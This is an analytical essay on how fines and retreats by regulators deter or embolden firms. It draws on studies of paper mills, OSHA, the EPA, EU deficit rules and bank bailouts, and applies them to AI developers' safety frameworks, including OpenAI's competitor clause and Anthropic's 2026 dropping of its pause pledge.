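Distance protects AI companies from foreign competitors less than it protects paper mills, because customers can switch to a foreign AI service online. But a law that applies to every company selling in a country could cover foreign developers, whereas a state's water regulator had no power over a mill across the border.

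Competition can also strengthen deterrence. The model covers industries in which a company becomes less aggressive when its competitor does. If Birch had been cutting its safety tests only to keep up with Alder, a fine that slowed Alder down would relieve that pressure. Birch would then have a reason to be more careful besides the risk of being fined itself. This resembles the assurance game in the earlier discussion of racing, while the two paper mills are closer to a game of chicken.

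### Neighbours and newspapers

A fine can deter only people who hear about it. According to surveys that Evans and colleagues cite, up to 90% of compliance officials at industrial firms knew of enforcement against other firms. Regulators publicize penalties, trade journals report them, and managers talk to each other.

Word of enforcement also spreads among households. Johannes Rincke and Christian Traxler's *Enforcement Spillovers* (2011), which shares its title with the factory study, examined whether Austrian households paid their television licence fee. Inspectors might have visited places where payment was already about to change, so Rincke and Traxler used snowfall to isolate the effect of inspections. Snow kept inspectors away but had no obvious connection with households' willingness to pay. The researchers found that for every three evaders inspectors caught, about one other household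 began to pay without having been visited.

The American workplace-safety regulator, OSHA, has used newspapers to publicize its penalties. In 2009 it began issuing press releases about penalized employers, generally when the penalty exceeded a fixed amount. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Matthew Johnson compared workplaces around employers just above this cut-off with workplaces around employers just below it. The two groups of employers had committed similar violations but received different amounts of publicity. After a press release, other workplaces complied better and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did.

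Publicity may explain why press releases had an effect when the notices to paper mills did not. A notice may be known only to the mill and its regulator, while a press release reaches workers, customers and neighbours. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were worried about how their workers would react. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) describes something similar for air pollution. When the EPA published a watch list of serious violators that had been slow to fix their problems, local politicians and environmental groups appear to have put pressure on them.

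Publicity might work on AI developers for the same reason, since they compete for a small number of researchers, some of whom care a great deal about safety. Amodei describes a similar pressure in his account of recruits telling other companies why they chose Anthropic. But the largest developers are already in the news almost every day, so the public would probably learn less from a press release about one of them than from one about an unknown factory.

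### Likely fines and large fines

A regulator can raise the expected cost of a violation by imposing fines more often or making them larger. If a company cares only about its average losses, a 50% chance of a $10,000 fine deters it as much as a 5% chance of a $100,000 fine, because both have an expected cost of $5,000.

The mills' regulators made little use of either method. They imposed about one fine for every 18 violations, so the average penalty per violation was only about $2,700. Mills might still have feared such fines because a violation could also bring legal fees, bad publicity and a worse relationship with the regulator. Shimshack and Ward add that even a small fine may suggest that the regulator is willing to be tough more generally, including by imposing severe penalties that nobody has yet seen.

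The mill data don't show whether the likelihood of a fine matters more than its size. In one version of the analysis, Shimshack and Ward replaced the yes-or-no record of fines with their total value. A 1% increase in that value was associated with a 0.11% fall in the chance of a violation. But most state-years had no fines at all, so the estimate largely reflects the difference between some fine and none. It is little help in deciding whether a regulator should fine one company $1 million or ten companies $100,000 each.

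Ten smaller fines help a regulator build a reputation because they give other companies ten chances to see how it behaves, whereas a single large fine might depend on unusually strong evidence or an unusually determined official. The expected-cost formula leaves out this advantage. But $10,000 fines would not stop a developer from releasing a model that earned it $10 million a day.

### Repeat violators

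Many regulators punish a company more heavily if it has broken the rules before. Blundell and colleagues describe a Texas oil refinery where, in 2011, workers closed a valve that should have stayed open. Pressure built up in a pipe, which leaked benzene and other chemicals. The refinery became a "high priority violator", a status that brings more inspections and higher fines. When it had another small leak in 2012, its fine was double the usual amount. By 2013 it was no longer a high priority violator, having invested in equipment to control and monitor pollution.

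Under this approach, a company that has made one mistake can fix it before facing a heavy fine, but has a strong reason not to make another. The regulator imposes fewer large fines and so avoids some legal and political trouble.

Blundell and colleagues estimated the effect of this using records on American industrial plants from 2007 to 2013. They inferred how costly inspections, fines and investment were to the plants from how the plants behaved, then simulated a system that ignored plants' past records. In the simulation, the damage from air pollution rose by 164% when total fines stayed the same, and keeping the damage constant required a 519% increase in fines. No regulator has tried such a system, so the accuracy of these figures depends on the model of the plants' decisions.

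Shimshack and Ward (2018), in *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, reached a very different conclusion for water pollution. They studied 1,001 industrial plants and classed those with serious violations in at least four months as frequent violators. On average, these plants paid about six times as much per violation as the others. Yet Shimshack and Ward estimated that an extra penalty would deter ten times as many violations if regulators aimed it at infrequent violators rather than frequent ones.

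A regulator seldom has to carry out a threat against a plant that seldom breaks the rules. Suppose it wants every plant to expect an average penalty of $5,000 per violation. It then has to impose an average of $500 a year on a plant that commits one violation in ten years, and $25,000 a year on a plant that commits five violations a year. If the regulator's costs rise in proportion to its penalties, the second threat costs fifty times as much to maintain. Frequent violators responded more to a given increase in the expected penalty, but not by enough to make up for the higher cost.

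The two studies reach different conclusions partly because they count different benefits. In their main analysis, Shimshack and Ward treat a plant's tendency to break the rules as fixed. This leaves out much of the purpose of escalating penalties, which is to make plants improve to avoid or escape a bad record. Their calculation is more useful for deciding where a regulator should put a little extra effort, while Blundell and colleagues' is more useful for deciding whether a regulator should consider past records at all.

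Shimshack and Ward's argument implies that if serious violations by AI developers turn out to be rare, a credible threat against a mostly law-abiding developer would take few of the regulator's resources. The regulator would hardly ever have to act on the threat, but it would also have few opportunities to show that the threat was real. In the example of Alder and Birch, a regulator that never had to punish anyone gained no reputation from their compliance.

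### A fine that became a price

A fine can also make the people who face it behave worse. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Israel where parents sometimes collected their children late, so that a teacher had to stay behind. Six introduced a small fine for parents who were more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals at those centres roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres abolished the fine.

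One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, but the fine made being late seem more like paying for a service. In the earlier notation, the fine slightly increased the penalty *F* but may have increased the gain *G* by more, because parents could now enjoy the extra time without guilt.

Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents learned from the fine how lenient the centre was. Before the fine, parents didn't know how the centre would react if they were often late, and some may have feared that it would ask them to leave. A small fine suggested that nothing worse would happen. Parents still knew this after the fine ended, which explains why late arrivals stayed high.

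A regulator of AI could make the same mistake. If a developer released a dangerous model without the tests it had promised and was fined only $50,000, its competitors might conclude that skipping tests costs $50,000, which might worry them less than a vague threat would have. They could also find it easier to justify skipping tests to their own staff, since the company would have "paid its fine".

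The day-care study's result doesn't necessarily generalize to companies. The centres charged every late parent a known amount, whereas the mills' regulators punished a few violations with fines that ranged from $500 to $600,000, so a mill could not treat a fine as a fixed price for polluting. Mills also knew already that they could be fined, so a new fine was more likely to raise their estimate of the risk of polluting than to lower it.

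### How far AI resembles water pollution

The best evidence of general deterrence comes from industries with many similar firms. Shimshack and Ward could compare mills that used the same basic processes under 23 different authorities, only some of which imposed fines in a given year. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models. If a regulator fined one of them and the rest became more careful, researchers would have no similar group under a different regulator to show what the rest would have done without the fine.

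Violations are also harder to measure in AI. A mill reports a quantity every month, and anyone can compare it with the number in its permit. A developer's promise to test a model properly includes no such number, and the developer holds most of the evidence of whether it kept the promise. If it pays a fine, its competitors may not know exactly what it did wrong, or whether they are doing the same thing.

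The mills' regulators had decades of practice, inspected each mill about once a year and together issued enough fines for researchers to study, though no single state sanctioned mills especially often. Developers of advanced AI have no comparable history to judge their regulators by. A first fine could therefore change their expectations a great deal, but they would have little idea whether a second would follow.

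Compliance was also fairly cheap for the mills. They could often reduce pollution by training staff better or taking more care with maintenance, so even a modest increase in the expected penalty was enough to change their behavior. A developer may have to delay its most valuable product to comply, in which case the same increase would have much less effect.

Having so few firms could still strengthen deterrence in one respect. In the study of factories, fines had the greatest effect on other factories in the same state and industry, whose managers were probably most likely to think they could be next. If a regulator fined one leading AI developer, the others would hear about it within hours and would find it hard to believe that the regulator had overlooked them.

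## What happens when an enforcer is seen to back down?

A regulator that fines AI developers will eventually let a violation pass, perhaps because it lacks evidence, money or political support. In the example of Alder and Birch, Birch's belief that the regulator was tough fell more when the regulator spared Alder than it rose when the regulator punished Alder. If real companies reason like Birch, being seen to back down could hurt a regulator more than imposing a fine helps it.

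The evidence on retreats is weaker than that on fines. Regulators rarely announce that they will stop enforcing a rule, and when they do, it is often because of an emergency that also changes how companies behave.

### The EPA during the pandemic

On 26 March 2020 the EPA announced that it would be lenient with companies that broke environmental rules because of COVID-19. Its head of enforcement, Susan Bodine, wrote in *COVID-19 Implications for EPA's Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Program* (2020) that the agency did not expect to seek penalties for missed monitoring, testing and reporting if it agreed that the pandemic was the cause and the company could document this. The policy did not cover crimes, and Bodine expected full compliance once it ended. According to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19* (2020), the EPA applied the policy retroactively from 13 March and set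 it to end on 31 August.

Companies had reason to think the retreat went further than its narrow written terms. Six days before the announcement, the head of the American Petroleum Institute, an oil and gas lobby, had asked President Trump for relief from the same kind of requirement. Grist's *The EPA cut back enforcement during COVID* quotes Joel Mintz, a former EPA lawyer, who thought companies and states took the policy to mean that the agency was "basically suspending enforcement". The EPA denied this and pointed to more than 100 criminal and 460 civil cases it had begun between mid-March and the end of July.

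Companies monitored less. EDGI, a network of researchers who track federal environmental data, found in *More Permission to Pollute* that companies carried out 40% fewer smokestack tests in March and April than a year earlier. Grist reports that more than 16,500 facilities failed to file water quality reports in those months, although only 325 had told the EPA they would be unable to. But the policy excused missed tests and reports, and a company that skips a test is not necessarily polluting more.

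Other enforcers also responded, but in different ways. Some state agencies followed the EPA and together granted more than 3,000 waivers from their own rules. Nine states sued the EPA, arguing that its retreat forced them to do more enforcement themselves.

#### Did pollution rise?

Persico and Johnson (2020), in *Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic*, tested whether the policy affected air quality. They compared counties with six or more industrial sites on a federal register of toxic releases to counties with one to five. If the policy led factories to pollute more, air quality should have worsened more in the counties with more sites.

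The paper uses daily readings from 24 February to 25 April 2020. After the announcement, fine particle pollution in the counties with more sites rose by 0.82 micrograms per cubic metre relative to the other counties. The paper mostly reports this as a 12% increase, but gives 9% in one place. The same comparison for March in each of the three previous years showed no major difference between the two groups, so normal seasonal change is unlikely to explain the rise.

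The pandemic is much harder to rule out as a cause. One journal rejected the study after referees pointed out that factories might have polluted more because their workers were ill. In response, Persico dropped every county that had reported a COVID-19 case before the announcement, and the rise in pollution remained about the same. This weakens the objection, but a factory could be short of staff in a county with no reported cases. Bodine's memo mentioned travel restrictions, missing contractors and laboratories that could not return results on time.

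The 2020 version of the pollution estimate adjusts for stay-at-home orders and for how far people travelled, but not for the weather, which strongly affects how long particles stay in the air. The monitors also measured air across a whole county, so they could not show whether a factory had polluted it, or which one. Persico did find that the counties where pollution rose had more factories on the EPA's list of high priority violators. This is consistent with habitual offenders taking advantage of the policy, but those factories may also have had older equipment that needed more attention.

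The published version, *The effects of increased pollution on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Persico and Johnson, 2021), still attributes the rise to the change in enforcement. The change probably contributed, given the previous years' figures, but how much is uncertain. Even a perfect estimate for those weeks would not show whether the EPA's reputation suffered. Factories may have polluted more because fines were less likely that spring, without changing their view of how the agency would behave afterwards.

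### Coal plants without inspectors

An earlier lapse at the same agency separates these two effects better. During the federal government shutdown of 2018–19, the EPA sent home about 95% of its employees, including nearly 600 pollution inspectors (Zhang, Li and Khanna, *Coal plants emitted more pollution during the last government shutdown*, 2025). It did so because it had run out of money, not because it had decided to be lenient, and companies could expect the inspectors to return once politicians agreed on a budget.

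*Firm Behavior under Unanticipated Change in Regulation* (Zhang, Li and Khanna, 2020) studied 204 coal-fired power plants during the 30 days when inspectors were away. Satellite readings suggest that particle pollution within 3 kilometres of the plants was 15% to 20% higher than expected from the same plants on the same dates in the previous five winters.

The plants' emissions of sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides did not detectably rise. Sensors inside the smokestacks record those gases continuously, even when the government is closed, so inspectors could have found any excess in the records in February. No such sensors recorded the particles. The lack of a rise in the gases makes other explanations less likely, because a cold spell or a surge in electricity demand should have raised all three pollutants. Zhang and colleagues also found no sign that plants had switched to dirtier coal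 or less efficient equipment. They concluded that plants had saved money by turning off the devices that remove particles from smoke, and they kept this finding in the published version, *Monitoring and Enforcement and Environmental Compliance* (2025).

The satellite evidence has gaps, since clouds and snow often block the view in winter. In 2018–19 the researchers had usable satellite readings for fewer than one in five of the plant-days with smokestack data. They also had no comparison group of plants that kept their inspectors during the shutdown.

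After the inspectors returned, Zhang and colleagues followed the plants for another 57 days and could not distinguish their particle pollution from that of earlier winters. Plant operators seem to have responded to the chance of an inspection that week without concluding that the EPA had become weak. Interviewed for the E&E News article *Coal pollution rose in last shutdown as EPA inspections stopped*, Khanna compared them to drivers who speed when they think nobody will catch them.

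An AI regulator with too few staff could benefit from a record like the one the smokestack sensors provide. If a developer had to log its safety tests in a form it could not alter later, it would have less reason to skip them while the regulator was busy elsewhere.

### France and Germany's deficits

The EPA lapsed twice, each time at least partly because of an outside event. European finance ministers had more choice in November 2003, when they declined to pursue a case against France and Germany.

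The Stability and Growth Pact limited each member's budget deficit to 3% of national output. A government that stayed above the limit would receive a series of warnings and could eventually be fined. France's fine might have reached €3 billion, according to DW's *EU delays Action on French Budget Deficit*. France and Germany had both exceeded the limit in 2002 and 2003 and looked likely to do so again in 2004.

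The European Commission, which proposes each step, suggested a compromise. According to a US diplomatic cable published by Scoop, a New Zealand news site, France and Germany would get an extra year to reduce their deficits, but the ministers would formally find that the two countries had ignored earlier recommendations and would move them to the stage just below sanctions. The Commission hoped this would satisfy smaller countries that resented the extra year. On 25 November the ministers granted the extra year but rejected the rest. Germany's finance minister, Hans Eichel, led the opposition.

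The other members both watched the case and judged it. The Netherlands, Austria and Finland had refused to support an earlier postponement for France. The European Central Bank's *Statement of the Governing Council on the ECOFIN Council conclusions* warned of "serious dangers", and Agence Europe (2003) called the decision a severe blow to the pact's credibility. Others thought it less of a surrender. An EU Council expert quoted in another cable, Scoop's *Cablegate*, argued that the ministers had only put the procedure on hold to keep the threat of sanctions.

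These reactions show that people expected the decision to weaken the pact, but not what other governments then did with their budgets. A later deficit in Italy or Portugal, for example, could have resulted from the decision or from the same slow growth that had hurt France and Germany. Governments also revised the pact in 2005, which makes the years before and after hard to compare. And every country that shared the euro had seen the ministers back down, so there was no similar group to compare them with.

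Governments may also have learned little from the decision. The two largest economies in the euro area had been over the limit for two years without paying a fine, and any penalty needed the votes of ministers who might one day want leniency themselves. The ECB thought that even the Commission's compromise had stretched the rules to their limit. If a government already saw a 5% chance that its colleagues would ever fine it, the decision could lower that estimate by at most five percentage points.

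Smaller members could also have drawn the narrower lesson that the pact did not apply to France and Germany. Finland would have been unwise to assume that it could gather as many votes as Germany had. Similarly, if an AI regulator excused the largest developer, a small company might still expect the regulator to be as strict with it as before, while another large developer could reasonably expect to be excused too.

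### Banks that expect a rescue

Governments often say they will let badly run banks fail, then rescue them because the failure would hurt everyone else. If lenders expect a rescue, they have little reason to charge a risky bank more, so the bank can take risks cheaply, a problem economists call moral hazard.

The German state guaranteed the debts of the country's savings banks until a lawsuit forced it to stop in 2001. Because the lawsuit ended the guarantee, rather than a change in the banks' finances, *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* could treat the change as a natural experiment. It used accounts from 1996 to 2006 for 452 savings banks and a control group of 877 other German banks. After the guarantee ended, the savings banks stopped lending to their riskiest borrowers, while the other banks showed no such change.

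This is good evidence that banks take fewer risks when they stop expecting a rescue. It is less direct evidence about backing down, because here the government became firmer, and it did so by changing the law. A single rescue does not change the law, so other banks have to guess whether the government would rescue them too.

*Competition, Risk-shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies* used credit ratings to estimate which banks in a large sample from OECD countries could expect government support. Banks took much more risk when more of their competitors had such protection. The protected banks themselves did not take much more risk, except those that were publicly owned. That exception is consistent with the German result, since local governments back most German savings banks.

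The unprotected banks may not have expected a rescue. A bank with government backing can borrow cheaply and undercut its rivals. That lowers the rivals' profits, so they have less to lose by taking big risks. In that case the retreat changed the unprotected banks' payoffs, much as a fine on one paper mill affected its competitors by raising the price of paper.

*Bank Bailouts and Competitive Distortions* (Cardillo, Fiordelisi and Ricci, 2023) found a smaller effect. It studied European banks between 2007 and 2017 that resembled rescued banks but received no help, and found only weak evidence that they took more risk after similar banks were rescued. Their profit margins shrank during the financial crisis, partly because they had to pay more to borrow. If lenders had become confident that the government would save these banks too, borrowing should have become cheaper.

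A rescue could even make other banks more careful. Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski (2014), in *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance*, point out that a prudent bank may still collapse if other banks do, which reduces the reward for prudence. A rescue that prevents contagion restores some of that reward. Their argument is theoretical, and it is strongest when rescued banks gain little from the rescue and the risk of contagion is high.

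### Does one retreat undo several firm acts?

In Alder and Birch's model, a regulator that drops one case permanently loses its reputation for toughness, however many fines it imposed before. Even tough regulators drop some cases in practice, so observers have to consider how much more likely a weak regulator would have been to drop the same case.

Suppose Birch initially sees an even chance that the regulator is tough. In normal times, a tough regulator punishes 90% of violations and a weak one 30%. Each fine triples the odds that the regulator is tough (0.9/0.3), so two fines raise Birch's belief from 0.5 to 0.9. A dropped case then divides the odds by seven (0.7/0.1), which brings the belief back to 0.56 and cancels nearly all the gain from the two fines.

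In an emergency, even a tough regulator drops many cases, so Birch learns less from each. The table starts from a belief of 0.9 and changes only the circumstances of the dropped case:

| Circumstances | Chance that a tough regulator drops the case | Chance that a weak regulator drops it | Birch's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tough regulator never drops a case | 0% | 70% | 0 |
| Normal times | 10% | 70% | 0.56 |
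| An emergency | 60% | 90% | 0.86 |
| No regulator could have acted | 100% | 100% | 0.90 |

The coal plants fit the last row. Inspectors could not work during the shutdown whatever their resolve, and the plants behaved normally as soon as inspectors returned. The deficit decision was closer to normal times, because the ministers could have voted the other way. The EPA's pandemic policy lies between the two, and companies that knew about the oil lobby's request may have thought the pandemic was partly an excuse. Mercer's theory suggests they wouldn't have, since people tend to attribute behaviour they like to circumstances, and polluters presumably liked the policy.

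In Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's figures on armed disputes, a recent retreat raised a country's risk of a new challenge only slightly more than a long spell without a victory did. The comparison is rough because the figure for retreats leaves out challenges from the opponent the country had yielded to, while the figure for victories includes challenges from former opponents.

Firm action can also lose its effect, as fines on paper mills largely did by the second year. In banking, *Bailouts and Moral Hazard* found that the collapse of the American bank Lehman Brothers in 2008, which the US government did not prevent, reduced moral hazard only in the short run. The effect wore off as the damage to the rest of the financial system became clear. Having seen that damage, banks could reasonably doubt that any government would stand firm again. An AI regulator might have the same problem if its first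 big penalty bankrupted a developer that hospitals and banks relied on.

A regulator can recover its reputation after dropping a case, except in the extreme case where tough regulators never drop one. In the normal-times example, two more fines would raise Birch's belief from 0.56 to 0.92. A water regulator with hundreds of mills could find two suitable cases within months, but a regulator of five AI developers might wait years. The AI regulator would therefore have more reason to explain why it dropped a case, as Bodine did in 2020, and to give reasons the other developers could check.

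## Did AI developers copy each other's safety commitments and retreats?

AI developers have made detailed safety promises only since 2023, and there are too few cases for the statistical methods economists used to study paper mills. But developers date their published safety frameworks and often list what they changed, so outsiders can see who moved first and sometimes who borrowed from whom.

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. It promised that if a model became able to do something dangerous, such as help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would need a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), before going further. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said at the Council on Foreign Relations in early 2025 that within a few months "the other companies all followed suit" (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of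 Anthropic*). If he was right, this would be an important case of one developer's commitment leading others to make their own.

### How quickly others followed

OpenAI's first safety framework dates from 18 December 2023, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced Google DeepMind's on 17 May 2024. The frameworks from Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, came much later.

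| Developer | First framework | Time after Anthropic's | Nearest government summit on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | 3 months | Britain, about seven weeks earlier |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | 8 months | Seoul, four days later |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 months | Paris, the same month |
| xAI (a draft) | February 2025 | 17 months | Paris, the same month |

Amodei's "all" is therefore too strong. A year later, Anthropic (2026) claimed only that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". Even that is a stretch for Google DeepMind, which took eight months.

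In 2023 and early 2024, Anthropic's policy had not yet required it to make any large public sacrifice. It first applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind copied Anthropic, they could only have been responding to its promise rather than a show of resolve.

### Imitation or a common shock?

Companies that do the same thing one after another may be reacting to the same outside event, which economists call a common shock. They may also share ideas. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI until the end of 2020, and METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, published a general proposal for responsible scaling policies a week after Anthropic released its own. OpenAI might have written a similar policy even if Anthropic hadn't.

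Governments were also pressing for frameworks. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, promised to publish frameworks before the Paris summit the following February. California, New York and the European Union later passed laws or wrote codes that require such frameworks. These rules came too late to explain the first frameworks, but companies working on later ones could anticipate the rules.

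Imitation should produce some evidence that a common shock wouldn't. A follower should move soon after the leader instead of waiting for the next summit, and it may borrow the leader's terms or wording. Some companies should also follow even if no government has asked them to.

#### Timing

AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* shows that OpenAI was already developing its framework by 26 October 2023, just over five weeks after Anthropic published its own. The timing is consistent with imitation, but OpenAI disclosed this work in an update written for the British summit, which gave it another reason to have a framework to present.

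The summits explain the timing of the later frameworks better than imitation does. Google DeepMind published in the week before the Seoul summit, where it planned to discuss the framework with other companies, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*. More publications came shortly before the Paris summit. Besides Meta's framework and xAI's draft, Google DeepMind released a second version of its framework on 4 February 2025, which AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* records, and OpenAI (2025) reported on its voluntary commitments on 7 February. Imitation of Anthropic alone does not obviously explain why Meta waited 17 months and then published just before a deadline it had accepted.

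#### Borrowed text

The early frameworks have a similar structure but use different terms. Anthropic used AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* used a scorecard and "tracked risk categories", and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set "Critical Capability Levels". OpenAI linked to METR's proposal in its beta framework, and its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* credited METR, not Anthropic, with introducing the idea.

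The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains much better evidence of borrowing. In October 2024, Anthropic had begun writing one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. OpenAI adopted a similar pair six months later and said in a footnote that this "parallels" Anthropic's policy. Some of the change was just a new name, since OpenAI's capabilities report had previously been its scorecard. OpenAI said in another footnote that Meta's framework helped it decide which risks to track. Meta had published that framework barely two months earlier, so it influenced OpenAI despite starting much later.

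Developers have not adopted many of each other's better safety practices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%. The scores involve judgement and cover only what companies wrote down, but a gap this wide suggests that copying has been selective. Anthropic's 2023 framework, for example, made a senior officer responsible for the policy. Two years later, no other company in the study described a comparable post in detail.

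#### Companies under no pressure

The clearest sign of imitation would be a safety framework from a company that had made no promises to governments and expected no law to apply to it. Meta and xAI don't qualify, because both had signed the Seoul commitments. OpenAI comes closest, because it published its framework in December 2023, before signing them. But it had made other voluntary commitments in July 2023 and had just reported on them for the British summit.

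Anthropic may also have influenced Meta indirectly. The Seoul commitments called for thresholds and matching safeguards, much as Anthropic and METR had proposed, and Anthropic says that its policy and others like it later informed legislation. The summit plausibly helped spread Anthropic's example to companies that would not have followed it on their own. Even so, Anthropic would deserve credit more for the design of the framework than for Meta's decision to publish one.

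OpenAI probably took some encouragement from Anthropic in 2023 and certainly drew on its work in 2025. The summit deadline better explains what Meta and xAI did.

#### A more expensive precaution

Safeguards are better evidence of commitment than documents, because they use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions. After Anthropic began using ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, some other companies introduced similar classifiers, which screen conversations for help with biological weapons. Anthropic counts this among the successes of its policy and gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example.

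But in April 2025, a month before Anthropic acted, OpenAI promised not to release a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon until it had strong safeguards. It also wrote that its next systems were close to being dangerous. The companies' models were improving at a similar pace, so each would have reached its own threshold at about the same time even if it had ignored the others.

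### Clauses about careless rivals

The same April 2025 framework lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards if a competitor behaves recklessly. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a line saying that OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That line comes from the announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The full clause sets these conditions:

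- OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a system above one of OpenAI's danger thresholds without comparable safeguards.
- It may lower its safeguards only for the same kind of capability, such as biology or cybersecurity.
- It must judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
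- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to prove this.

The condition about overall risk is easiest to meet in the situation the clause describes. If one chatbot already explains to anyone how to make a virus, a second that does the same may add little danger. The last condition is a firmer limit. Two companies with the same clause could not keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other, since each would have to stay more careful than the other. But OpenAI could still lower its safeguards almost to the level of the least careful company. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10 and OpenAI was at 8, a single competitor's release at 2 might let it drop to 3, even if every other company stayed at 7. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors, as several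 companies do, could let standards weaken across the industry.

Anthropic had a similar clause first. Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic did this, it would have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate.

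OpenAI's clause followed six months later, the same interval as for the reports. OpenAI may have copied this too, though it doesn't credit Anthropic for it as it does for the reports. OpenAI says it revised its framework partly because more companies were now building advanced models. These included DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose success in early 2025 worried American companies. Growing competition could have led both Anthropic and OpenAI to want a way out of their commitments.

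Two other retreats that spring came a month apart but look unrelated. OpenAI stopped requiring its framework to track persuasion risks, such as the use of AI for political propaganda. In May, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to no longer require protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders. If one company had been copying the other, they would more likely have weakened the same commitment.

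### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic made a much larger retreat on 24 February 2026. In its original policy, it had promised to stop building larger models, or to hold back their release, if it became able to build them before it could follow the required safety procedures. The third version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), omits that promise.

Anthropic now separates what it will do whatever other developers do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For instance, it will keep its existing ASL-3 protections, but it only recommends that the industry adopt security strong enough to stop a state from stealing models. It also promises to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of nonbinding goals on which it will grade itself, and a Risk Report every three to six months.

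Anthropic gives competition as its reason. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the company that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Semafor, a news site, reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, saw little interest in regulation from the US government, and thought that some of the safeguards it would eventually need were impossible for one company to build.

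Anthropic retreated because of what it expected competitors to do. It concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it was not copying a competitor that had abandoned a similar pledge. It acted like a player in the assurance game who races after losing confidence that the other will hold back.

#### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix describes two situations in which Anthropic would still delay a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could replace or greatly speed up a large team of top researchers in a field such as weapons development or AI itself. Anthropic would delay if it was clearly ahead of everyone else and could not yet make a strong case that the risk was contained. It would also delay if all its close competitors could make such a case but Anthropic had not matched their safety.

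| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | Policy from October 2024 | Policy from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None is close behind | Pause if safeguards are inadequate | Delay until there is a strong safety case |
| All have strong safety measures | Pause if safeguards are inadequate | Delay until it matches them |
| At least one lacks equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards | No duty to delay |
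| It cannot tell | Pause if safeguards are inadequate | No clear duty to delay |

The last row may matter most. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and lower them only if competitors fell short, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. The old rule required Anthropic to hold back when it knew little about its competitors, and the new one generally doesn't. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

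The appendix also turns imitation into a rule. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to do so. It won't necessarily delay a model to get there. A competitor with a cheap and visible improvement could therefore expect Anthropic to follow, but one that had made a large sacrifice could not. (Whether companies could make such promises to each other is a separate matter.)

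### Did the retreat devalue everyone's promises?

Williams and Freund assessed the change for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, though the views are their own. They disliked the change at first but became more positive after studying it more closely. Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place, and they thought it was better for the company to admit that it would not keep a promise than to leave the promise standing. The old pledge had also given Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a pause.

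They still saw a loss, because a pause required by the old policy would have credibly signaled that Anthropic thought the danger was serious. A report calling the risk unacceptable would not have the same effect if Anthropic released the model anyway. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so the pledge had little credibility with them to begin with.

The blogger thezvi judged the change more harshly in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He agreed that announcing it was more honest than quietly breaking the pledge later, but he thought Anthropic had broken promises that people had relied on. He wrote that from now on "there are no commitments, only statements of intent". He reported that some observers went further and decided that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. He also expected the change to make other developers less willing to accept losses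 for safety.

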